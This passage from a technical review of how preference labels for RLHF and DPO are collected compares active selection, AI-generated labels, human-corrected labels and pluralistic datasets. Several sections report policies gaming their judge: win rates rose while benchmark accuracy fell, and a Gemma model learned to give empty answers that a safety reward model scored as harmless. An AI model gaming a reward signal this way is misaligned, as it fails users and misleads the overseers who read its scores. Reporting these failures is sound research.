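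### Results with the policy's own answers

Oh and colleagues tested active selection in online DPO. In each cycle, the policy writes candidate answers, a judge labels some of the pairs, and the policy trains on the labeled pairs. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with three seeds per setting.

The active rule first keeps the prompts for which the policy's output is most uncertain, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The comparison rule picks pairs at random and gets the same number of labels.

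The labels came from three open reward models and three versions of GPT-5. The judge that labelled the data also compared the trained policy's answers with the SFT model's. Because this comparison can favour a policy for matching the judge's biases, the researchers also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The table shows some of their results.

| Task, judge and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
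|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |

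Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, and active selection in the other 10. With the GPT-5 judges, which are probably the best of the six judges, random choice was ahead in all six comparisons.

Active selection also made each cycle about 20 times slower, at 181 seconds instead of 9. Oh and colleagues consider this a serious drawback. They are right for AI labels, but the delay would hardly matter for human labels. At $5 per GPU-hour, the extra time costs $0.24 per cycle, about half the price of one crowd label, and each cycle labels a whole batch.

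### When the win rate rises and the model gets worse

Some policies in these experiments scored higher with the judge but became worse at answering questions. When the judge was DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, win rates often passed 90% while benchmark accuracy dropped by more than 10 points. One Llama model trained this way replied with a remark about a rigged election when asked what naphthalene does.

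The results were even odder with the Beaver reward model, which specializes in safety. Before training, Gemma-2B's answers to 16 test prompts averaged 206 characters. After 300 steps, 15 of the 16 were empty, and after 500 steps all were. The win rate was above 70% by then, because an empty answer is harmless. A team that watched only the win rate would have concluded that its labels were working well.

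Active selection seemed to prevent some of these collapses in Gemma-2B. On harmlessness, random choice lowered the model's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while active selection left it almost unchanged. This evidence is thin because there were only three seeds. The average loss of 9.6 points had a standard deviation of 15.9, which is what we would see if one run lost about 28 points and the other two lost nothing. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost similar amounts with both active selection and random choice. A Llama model trained with DeBERTa on the same task lost 9.4 points on average with active selection and gained 1.1 with random choice.

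### Why do the two studies disagree?

The most obvious difference is where the answers came from. With 30 models of very different sizes, there are large gaps for DPO to train on, but most random pairs miss them, so a rule that finds them can help a lot. Answers are more alike if one policy writes them all. Oh and colleagues suggest that such answers already suit the policy so well that any pair will do, but they did not test this.

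In a partial test in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DRTS's DPO gain fell from +0.112 to +0.017 when it could choose only among answers from the 15 largest models. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was +0.090, so it depends on having weak answers as well as strong ones. The test didn't include random choice among the 15 largest models' answers, though, and answers from 15 strong models aren't equivalent to answers from one policy.

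The studies also differ in how their selection rules measure the gap between answers, although both rules end by picking a large one. DRTS uses an ensemble built on a well-trained reward model. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses the policy's implicit reward, which is zero for every answer at the start of training. Even later in training, this reward may be a poor guide to quality, since Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit and external margins.

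How pairs are chosen may matter more than where the answers come from. Xiao and colleagues used a separate reward model to pair up a single model's answers, and their choice of pairs changed the win rate by almost 14 points. A policy's own answers can evidently differ enough for selection to help, given a large sample and a good measure of quality. Neither study applied the same selection rule to both kinds of answers, so this explanation remains untested.

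The training target, meaning whether the labels train a policy or a reward model, explains less of the disagreement. It clearly affects which selection rule works best, since *ActiveUltraFeedback* tried the same rules for both and the best rule differed. But both studies trained policies with DPO, so the training target can't explain why active selection helped in one and not in the other. The studies did measure success differently. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used mostly fixed benchmarks, while the online experiments relied mainly on judgments from the same judge that labelled the pairs.

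### How many labels should be necessary?

Theory is more favourable to labelling close calls than the DPO experiments are. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study how many labels a learner needs to identify, with high probability, the better answer in every pair of a fixed collection. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Liu and colleagues explain that this assumption makes the Bradley–Terry model an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

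Let $z$ be this difference for one pair and $\theta^*$ the true weights, so that $z^\top\theta^*$ is the true difference in reward. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2_{H(\lambda,\theta^*)^{-1}}}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of the labels that goes to each pair. The matrix $H$ measures how much information those labels give about the weights, and the numerator is the resulting variance of the estimated reward difference for pair $z$. The fraction is large when a pair is hard to decide, either because the estimate is imprecise or because the answers are nearly tied. The best allocation makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible.

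Standard designs ignore the size of the reward difference and try to estimate every difference equally precisely, even when it is already clear which response is better. This can waste labels. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and labeling one gives no information about the others. The reward difference is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. Error falls as one over the square root of the number of labels, so deciding a pair with difference $\epsilon$ takes a number of labels proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, each easy pair needs one label and the close pair needs 100. A rule that spreads labels evenly must give every pair 100 labels, for a total of 10,000. A rule that stops labeling each pair once it is decided needs about 200. With $d$ pairs, of which one has difference $\epsilon$ and the rest have difference 1, the totals grow as $d/\epsilon^2$ and $d + 1/\epsilon^2$, respectively.

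Zhao and Jun propose a greedy rule for choosing which pair to label next. For each pair, it takes the half-width of the confidence interval around the estimated reward difference and subtracts the absolute value of the estimate. The result is positive only while the interval includes zero, which means it is still unclear which response is better. The rule selects the pair with the largest result.

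Their formal guarantee applies to a more elaborate method, which requires noticeably more labeling. After the adaptive rounds, it collects a second set of labels on all the pairs it chose, because the proof requires labels whose selection didn't depend on earlier answers. They also prove a lower bound. If the reward differences are bounded, no method with the same guarantee could improve on the $\rho^*$ term by more than a constant factor, ignoring logarithmic factors.

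The goal itself is a bigger problem for a team with a budget. A reward difference of 0.1 means that people prefer the better answer 52.5% of the time. Being reasonably sure which answer is better, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 1,600 labels, which cost $800 at the crowd price, but a policy loses almost nothing by getting such a pair wrong. Zhao and Jun defend the goal by arguing that a reward model should rank all answers well, not just find the best one, but they leave open how a better reward model affects the policy.

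They tested the greedy rule on HH by hiding the stored human labels and revealing each one when the rule selected its pair. They trained only the weights on features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, using batches of 50 labels. Over 50 runs, the rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than random choice, uncertainty sampling and three other methods. One of these, which selects pairs using only precision, did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up.

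The resulting reward models were also better at picking the best of eight answers to new prompts, as measured by two larger reward models. The estimates favored them over all five other methods at all three label budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that fewer human labels are needed, but it used a small reward model with fixed features.

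### Ranking a fixed list

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports a larger saving on a simpler problem. The aim was to recover the hidden values of 100 simulated items from randomly generated comparisons, in which items of similar value often tied or won by luck.

Their method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. After each round it estimates the probability $p$ that one item beats another and favours pairs with a high value of

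$$p\,(1-p)$$

The product of the two sides' chances of winning is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance, so the method mostly chooses closely matched pairs. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs took more than 17,500 comparisons to do better, about 7 times as many.

A hundred items form only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 comparisons are enough to compare each pair three or four times. Preference datasets spread their comparisons over far more answers, and a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present the method as a way to assemble data, not as a replacement for the reward model. The method could be useful for ranking a few dozen model versions or a fixed set of candidate answers, where the same items are compared repeatedly.

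### Would the savings survive real annotators?

None of these four studies collected new labels from people. *ActiveUltraFeedback* used a language model as the judge, Oh and colleagues used reward models and GPT-5, Zhao and Jun replayed old human labels, and Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos relied entirely on simulation.

The move from simulation to human annotators is likely to hurt results on close pairs most. Annotators presumably take longer over two nearly equal answers and disagree about them more, whereas a simulation counts every comparison the same. Replayed labels have a different limitation. A live team could ask five people about a close pair, as the theory assumes, but the HH dataset contains only one fixed label for each pair.

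Pairs with a large gap should be quick and fairly reliable to label, but finding them takes a good reward model, and the label counts don't include the data used to train that model. The selector in *ActiveUltraFeedback* started from a reward model already trained on many preference labels. Such a model is free to download for general chat prompts. Its estimates and error bars may be much less reliable in medicine or law, where labels might cost $10 each and savings would help most, and the experiments didn't cover those fields.

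Choosing pairs in batches also causes delays, because each round has to end before the next can begin. At 64 prompts per batch, 61,000 prompts take about 950 rounds. With an AI judge, the delay is computing time. Human annotators would need much larger batches, so most pairs would be chosen with an outdated model.

Whatever rule the team uses to choose pairs, it should also have people label some random ones. Actively chosen pairs are unusually easy or unusually close by design, so a reward model's accuracy on them is a poor measure of its accuracy on ordinary answers. Without random pairs, the team could not fairly tell whether the selection had helped.

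## Can AI-generated labels replace most human labels?

A team still has to pay for labels, however well it chooses its pairs. For $5,000 it can buy 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers or at least 500,000 from a language model. It could have a model label every pair, have people label only the pairs the model is likely to get wrong, or build pairs that need no labels because their preference order is known in advance.

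### All labels from an AI model

Training on AI preferences is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An early version was Anthropic's constitutional AI (2022), in which a model uses a list of written principles to compare answers. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, cite later research in which RLAIF performed about as well as RLHF on various tasks. They expected human labels to do better in their own test but found the opposite, which they reported as a negative result.

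They used 5,240 conversations from the public chatbot arena, with preferences from both users and GPT-4 Turbo. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with DPO on each set of labels. GPT-4 then scored the model's answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. The model scored 6.75 before this training, 6.72 after training on human labels and 6.99 after training on AI labels.

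GPT-4 might be biased towards a model trained on labels from its own model family, so three in-house annotators also compared the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The model trained on AI labels won 63 comparisons and lost 46, with 51 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten.

Other results from the same experiments cast doubt on the advantage of AI labels. When Devanathan and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for the human labels, the score rose to 7.18, but they did not tune it for the AI labels. They also flipped half of the labels in each set, which should leave almost no information about which answer is better. The scores hardly changed, at 7.08 for AI labels and 6.70 for human labels, so label quality probably had little to do with the gap between the two models. On the much larger UltraFeedback, flipping half the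 labels did lower the score, from 7.23 to 6.40.

*RLTHF* reports a larger comparison, in which GPT-4o labelled the HH and TL;DR pairs. Policies trained on GPT-4o's labels had lower win rates than policies trained on the original human labels, by 1.8 points on HH and 0.2 points on TL;DR. With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, both differences could be due to chance. The HH result is also hard to interpret because neither policy clearly beat the SFT model.

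*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from language models and from people with reference labels from annotators who could use search engines and language models. On objective pairs, where the better response depends mostly on facts or working code, language models agreed with the reference 75% of the time, and people without language-model tools agreed 81% of the time. On subjective pairs, the figures were 63% and 76%.

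If these disagreements were random errors, one human label would be worth about 1.5 AI labels on objective pairs and 4 on subjective ones, by the formula $(1-2e)^2$. A human label costs at least 50 times as much, so AI labels would be the better buy in both cases. But a model's errors often follow a pattern, so they don't average out as random errors do. If a model favours longer answers, for example, training on more of its labels reinforces that preference.

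Liu and colleagues found that different language models had strong biases of their own when labelling. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs from public datasets, many of them labelled by AI, to their starting data did not improve the reward model.

### People correct the doubtful labels

If AI errors follow patterns, a few human corrections in the right places might fix many labels at once. *RLTHF*, developed at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, tries to find those places with a reward model:

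1. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and the criteria for a good answer, then labels the pairs.
2. The team takes a random quarter of the pairs and trains a reward model on GPT-4o's labels.
3. The reward model scores the same pairs, and the team sorts them by the resulting margins.
4. The team flips the labels with the most negative margins without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above these, 4% of the quarter in each round.
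5. The next training set contains the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and the AI-labelled pairs with high margins. It leaves out AI-labelled pairs that look doubtful.
6. The team trains a new reward model on this set and returns to step 3. After six or seven rounds, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset, and the policy trains on those labels with DPO.

The team sets its cut-offs from the shape of the margins sorted from highest to lowest, which fall steeply, level off and then fall steeply again. The first bend marks the end of the pairs whose labels the reward model strongly supports, and the second marks the start of the suspect ones. If the first bend is at a margin of +2, the team flips every label with a margin below −2. To choose which AI labels to keep, it sets the cut-off well above the second bend in the early rounds and lowers it toward the bend as the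 labels improve.

On HH, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when they labeled 7%, or about 6,500 pairs. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained policy's answers to the SFT model's.

| Labels used for DPO | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
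| GPT-4o, with human labels on a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| *RLTHF*, with human labels on a chosen 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels on every pair | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Cleaned human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The policies matched full human annotation, and even beat it, with 6 to 7% of the labels. But the "human" labels in this experiment came from the existing datasets, not new annotators, and a reward model trained on all the human labels had already flipped 25% of the labels in HH and 20% in TL;DR. Each of the 9,700 labels therefore reflected patterns learned from all 161,000.

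This cleaning also made the simulated annotator unusually consistent. Real annotators often agree on only about 73% of pairs, so a reward model could hardly predict one person's raw choices with 90% accuracy. Here the reward model was partly learning to imitate another reward model, which is easier.

Real annotators would probably make more mistakes than usual, because the method sends them the hardest pairs. Repeating each human label four times would also give every mistake more weight, and the paper acknowledges that wrong human labels can spread through later rounds. A team could respond by asking five people about each of the 9,700 pairs. At $0.50 a label, this would cost about $24,000, compared with $80,500 for a single label on every pair in HH. However, the experiments don't show whether the method would still work with noisy annotators.

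The human labels barely improved accuracy without the rest of the method. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on HH from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.7% without any human labels, and 75.8% with human labels but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful AI labels.

This makes the comparison with random pairs less impressive. The paper reports that *RLTHF* gained up to 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as the random baseline, but that baseline, which the paper calls a "strawman approach", simply mixes the human labels into the AI ones. Chosen pairs also did badly when the researchers used their human labels in much the same way. Random pairs might do far better if the researchers repeated them and left out the doubtful AI labels, and choosing the pairs would then matter less.

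The method does suit human annotators in that it needs few rounds of labeling. Collecting labels over several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2 points over collecting them all at once, but very small batches brought no clear benefit. The researchers recommend about two batches, which avoids most of the waiting that active learning usually involves.

### A small human-checked set and millions of AI labels

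Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used human labels to curate a much larger collection of preference pairs. They gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models.

In the first stage, annotators carefully checked a small set of pairs, called the gold set. The reward model trained on other pairs, labelled by language models, and the gold set showed where it went wrong. For each gold pair, the team searched the unchecked data for $k$ similar pairs to label next. If the reward model gave the gold label a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, $k$ was 8. Otherwise it was

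$$k = \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A gold pair that the model found fairly uncertain, with $p = 0.6$, led to four new pairs, and one with $p = 0.95$ led to only one. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. The team repeated this eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.

The second stage needed no more human work. The team trained a separate reward model on the gold set alone, then used it, the best model from the first stage and the language models to decide which of the remaining labels to trust. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those they flipped. When two older public reward models were used as the filter instead, people agreed with only 71% of the kept labels and 60% of the flipped ones. The gold set evidently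 made the automatic filtering much better.

The researchers also tested what each part of the first stage contributed. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points over the starting model, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone. Another test varied what the annotators had to work with:

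| What annotators could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a language model's notes on what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 74.2 |

The annotators labelled a different set of pairs for each version, and the sets differed in quality by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from people who saw only the conversation and the answers could therefore be noise. Crowdworkers usually label pairs with only that information, so a team can't expect to gain 2 or 3 points just by replacing AI labels with ordinary crowd labels. The large gain came from people who looked up facts and had a model run the code.

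Such labels need not be expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, although some of them helped with the labelling without pay. They report that fewer than 500,000 pairs were fully verified by humans. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, the number would be closer to 100,000, or 0.4% of the final dataset.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Training with it also produced better policies. After supervised fine-tuning, a Llama model averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Further training with the new reward model raised that average to 40.9, compared with 34.4 for the better of two older reward models.

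These results don show how many human labels the method could save, because the team never compared it with buying more human labels. They also apply mainly to pairs where one answer is clearly better. Annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, followed guidelines that a language model had drafted for each pair, and discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this process may miss minority preferences.

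Their finding that language models add almost nothing on their own may also be out of date. Many of the models they used, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already weaker than the best reasoning models of the time, which the team could not afford to run on so much data.

### Pairs that need no judge

A team can avoid labelling altogether if it already knows which answer is likely to be better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tested this by always preferring a larger Qwen model's answer to a smaller one's. The resulting data worked well for DPO but not for reward models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such pairs can improve a policy even if neither answer is better than what the policy already writes. It attributes the improvement to the difference between the two answers, which it calls the delta.

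The researchers first tested the idea by counting bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used an average of 5.9 per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it used 4.4, because it imitated the examples. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it used 81.1 and made nearly every word a heading. The model had learned from the pairs to use more headings, and it went far past the three in the preferred answers. When the researchers reversed the pairs, the average fell to 1.1.

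They then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In its original recipe, large models answered 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced this data with unscored pairs of answers from two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before preference training, 63.0 after training on the original data and 63.4 after training on the unscored pairs. The same Qwen pairing also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2, another open model, averaging 55.0 against 54.8.

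A simple classification model shows why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Suppose that the correct weights are $\theta^*$, and that the better teacher's weights $\theta_c$ and the worse teacher's weights $\theta_r$ all have length 1. Each teacher's weights then consist of a part that points towards $\theta^*$ and an error at right angles to it:

$$\theta_c = \alpha_c\theta^* + e_c, \qquad \theta_r = \alpha_r\theta^* + e_r$$

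Here $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how well each teacher agrees with the correct weights. Preferring the better teacher's answers moves the student, on average, in the direction

$$\theta_c - \theta_r = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (e_c - e_r)$$

The first term points towards the correct weights whenever $\alpha_c$ is larger than $\alpha_r$, even if both are small. The second term is noise. With thousands of weights, two random errors are almost at right angles to the student's own error, so the noise rarely makes that error worse as long as training stops in time. For example, if the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 weights.

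Real models' errors aren't random, however. Mistakes cancel out when both models make them equally often, but the policy learns any bad habit that is stronger in the larger model. If the larger model flatters users more, for instance, the policy will learn to flatter, and the experiment with headings shows how extreme the flattery could become.

The size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers also matters. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's 5-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the policy worse than before training. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers suspect that when both answers are much better than the policy's own, DPO teaches it to avoid good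 answers.

They also found that once the chosen answers were about as good as the policy's own, improving them further helped little. Pan and colleagues, who trained the same starting model, found that the quality of the chosen answer mattered more than the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. Both findings could be right if the weakest chosen answers in Pan's experiment were worse than the policy's own.

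Ordering pairs by model size agreed with GPT-4o's judgment 80.5% of the time. Using GPT-4o's labels instead did not improve the average, which was 62.9 compared with 63.4 for the size order, so the judge was unnecessary for ordering these pairs.

In these experiments, though, the method replaced AI labels rather than human labels, and most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. Larger models are usually better at these, but they don't necessarily match a particular group's preferences better. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. If that held for these pairs, and GPT-4's disagreements with people were unrelated to its disagreements with the size order, the size order would match a person's choice only about 59% of the time.

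### Where developers still use people

Developers can build competitive open models using AI judgments instead of human labels in the preference data, as they did with Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. This doesn't remove human influence from the finished model, because people still wrote some of the example answers for Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning, and the models that supplied and scored the responses in the preference data were themselves shaped by earlier training.

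Automatic checks now do much of the labeling for tasks whose answers can be verified as right or wrong. Liu and colleagues describe rewards based on comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program's tests, but they argue that simple rules can't capture complex human preferences. They also found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code. In their process, annotators could consult language models but had to make the final judgment themselves.

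Written criteria can help judge some answers that fall between these checks and open-ended preferences. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that tests answers against a rubric, scored 82.1 on RewardBench 2, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.1 without a rubric. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the rubric, but one criterion can apply to thousands of answers.

*RLTHF* is meant for companies that pay for a model fine-tuned to their own needs but can't show the provider all their data. Here the company's own experts would label the doubtful pairs instead, since only they can see the data and know what the company wants.

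## What can only new human judgments supply?

Cleaning, selection, explanations and AI labels all rework information that people have already given, either to the team or to the developers of the models it uses. None of these methods can supply information that nobody gave. This information may be missing because the team left out some of its future users or a whole subject when collecting judgments, or because the model has started to write answers unlike any that people have judged. People may also disagree about what a good answer is, or change their minds.

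### People the team hasn't asked

To hear from more people, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 crowdworkers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, the source of the question about South Africa's president. The recruits included 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the census. Participants described their background and values, held about six conversations each and rated up to four models' answers to each opening prompt. An ID links each rating to the participant's profile. Paying participants £9 an hour for 70 minutes cost about $21,000 in total, or $0.77 per set of rated answers.

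The ranking of the models depended on who took part. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the US, and Mistral-7B was seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited other people less well than the models representative panels chose. Panels of 100 white Americans chose models that raised average satisfaction across the whole population, compared with representative panels, but left non-white participants worse off. A team that tracked only the average would have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model among Americans was a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when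 it appeared with other models.

PRISM participants all spoke English, and most were white, Western and educated. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, therefore collected Community Alignment in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their comparison of three datasets shows how much the coverage of people varies:

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
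|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Links choices to annotators | No | Yes | Yes |

This coverage was expensive. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At these rates, two and a half minutes of work would cost $1.17 to $3.75, compared with $0.50 at the crowd price.

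### When all the answers are alike

More annotators help little if they all choose between similar answers. The Community Alignment researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. Three answers were written to differ in values, for example by being traditional, secular or in between, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

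People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. Only 41% of the human preferences fell within the range of values that the models' English answers covered.

This affects ordinary data collection, in which annotators compare answers that one or more models wrote independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four such answers included at least one with traditional values, and 30% included at least one that emphasized economic and physical security. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and all four replies are secular, an annotator who would prefer a religious reply can't show it. Adding annotators wouldn't reveal that preference either, because they would choose from the same four replies.

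As a remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four answers together and make them represent diverse values, a method they call negatively correlated sampling. The first share rose from 15% to 60%, and the second from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether models could learn particular values from the resulting data. A GPT-4o judge labelled three sets of answers to PRISM's prompts: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from one model. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets won close to 50% of comparisons with the original model, while those fine-tuned on the third won around 70 to 90%.

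The same judge labelled all three sets, so the improvement came from the answers. Its labels were probably more consistent than those of a mixed group of people, yet the models learned little from answers that were too alike. But the judge also scored the trained models, so the test doesn't show that people with those values would be satisfied. A team should vary its answers before it pays for a broader group of annotators, but it will still need those annotators to find out what different people prefer.

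### What a 60–40 split hides

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a secular reply to the grieving user, A, and 40 prefer a reply that mentions faith, B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this split exactly with a reward difference of

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer B. If the reference model is equally likely to write either, the optimal policy under the RLHF objective writes A rather than B with odds of $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the policy writes A 98% of the time. Even when the reward model captures the split exactly, the policy almost never gives the 40% what they want.

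Raising $\beta$ to 1 makes the policy write A 60% of the time, but the policy has no information about which users prefer which reply. Only 52% of users would then get the one they prefer ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), compared with 60% if everyone got A. To do better, the team has to find out which 40% of users prefer the other reply.

Cleaning the data can't show why annotators chose B, because a reward model that scores A higher will mark all 40 votes for B as suspect, whatever the reasons for them. A language model can explain that B is comforting because it mentions faith, but it has no information about the annotator, so it will write much the same explanation for a retired priest as for a student who liked the tone.

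The labels may not show whether a minority exists. If 40% of votes favor B, it could be that 40% of people always prefer B, or that everyone wavers and picks B 40% of the time. With one anonymous vote per person, the team can't tell these cases apart, so it needs to ask the same people about a second, similar pair. About 52% will choose the same kind of reply both times if everyone wavers, compared with nearly all of them if their tastes are fixed.

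Finding out which people prefer B requires labels that come with some information about the annotators. If 70% of one group and 50% of another prefer A, asking 100 people from each will usually reveal the difference, which is about three standard errors. Those 200 labels cost $100 at the crowd price.

### How common are such disagreements?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several human judgments per pair of answers. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. Annotators often disagreed about length, format or what an unclear prompt was asking for. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the diverging MultiPref pairs they analysed and 24% of those from HelpSteer2.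 The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out pairs with high disagreement, so its users couldn't study them.

Ordinary reward models hardly distinguish pairs of answers that people disagree about from pairs they agree on. One model was trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined annotator scores for helpfulness, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and some the other. An LLM judge was no better. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73% of the agreed pairs and 76% of the strongly disputed ones.

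The researchers then trained reward models that predict a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer's reward. Such a model flags a pair as disputed when

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

is low, with $\lambda$ tuned on separate data. On MultiPref, it ranked a disputed pair as more disputed than an agreed one 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary reward models managed between 40% and 49%. The new model predicted individual preferences as accurately as the old ones, so the warning costs no accuracy. But it is a weak warning, the model needs several human labels per pair for training, and a large spread doesn't identify the people on either side.

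### Do preferences go out of date?

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists change over time among the main problems with human feedback. The best direct evidence suggests that general preferences change slowly. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries after two years. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, yet when shown the statement they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Among the themes in these statements, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50%.

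People may be inclined to agree with their own words, and nearly half edited the statement when they had the chance, though mostly slightly. Broad principles such as honesty are also likely to last longer than opinions on a current political dispute. A team with a two-year-old dataset can have annotators judge a few hundred of the old pairs again to find subjects on which the answers have changed, rather than replace the whole dataset because of its age.

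### Behaviour the model has only just acquired

Each round of training changes a model's answers, so they change faster than people's values do. When Meta developed Llama 2 in 2023, it collected weekly batches of human comparisons between answers from its latest chat models. This kept the reward model's training data similar to what the chat model was currently producing.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows why more labels on old answers may not be enough. Suppose people like longer answers up to 300 words and dislike them beyond that. A simple reward model trained only on answers of 50 to 200 words learns that longer is better, which is true within that range. Even unlimited comparisons of such answers would not reveal the turning point. Once the policy writes 600-word answers, the reward model rewards it for writing even more.

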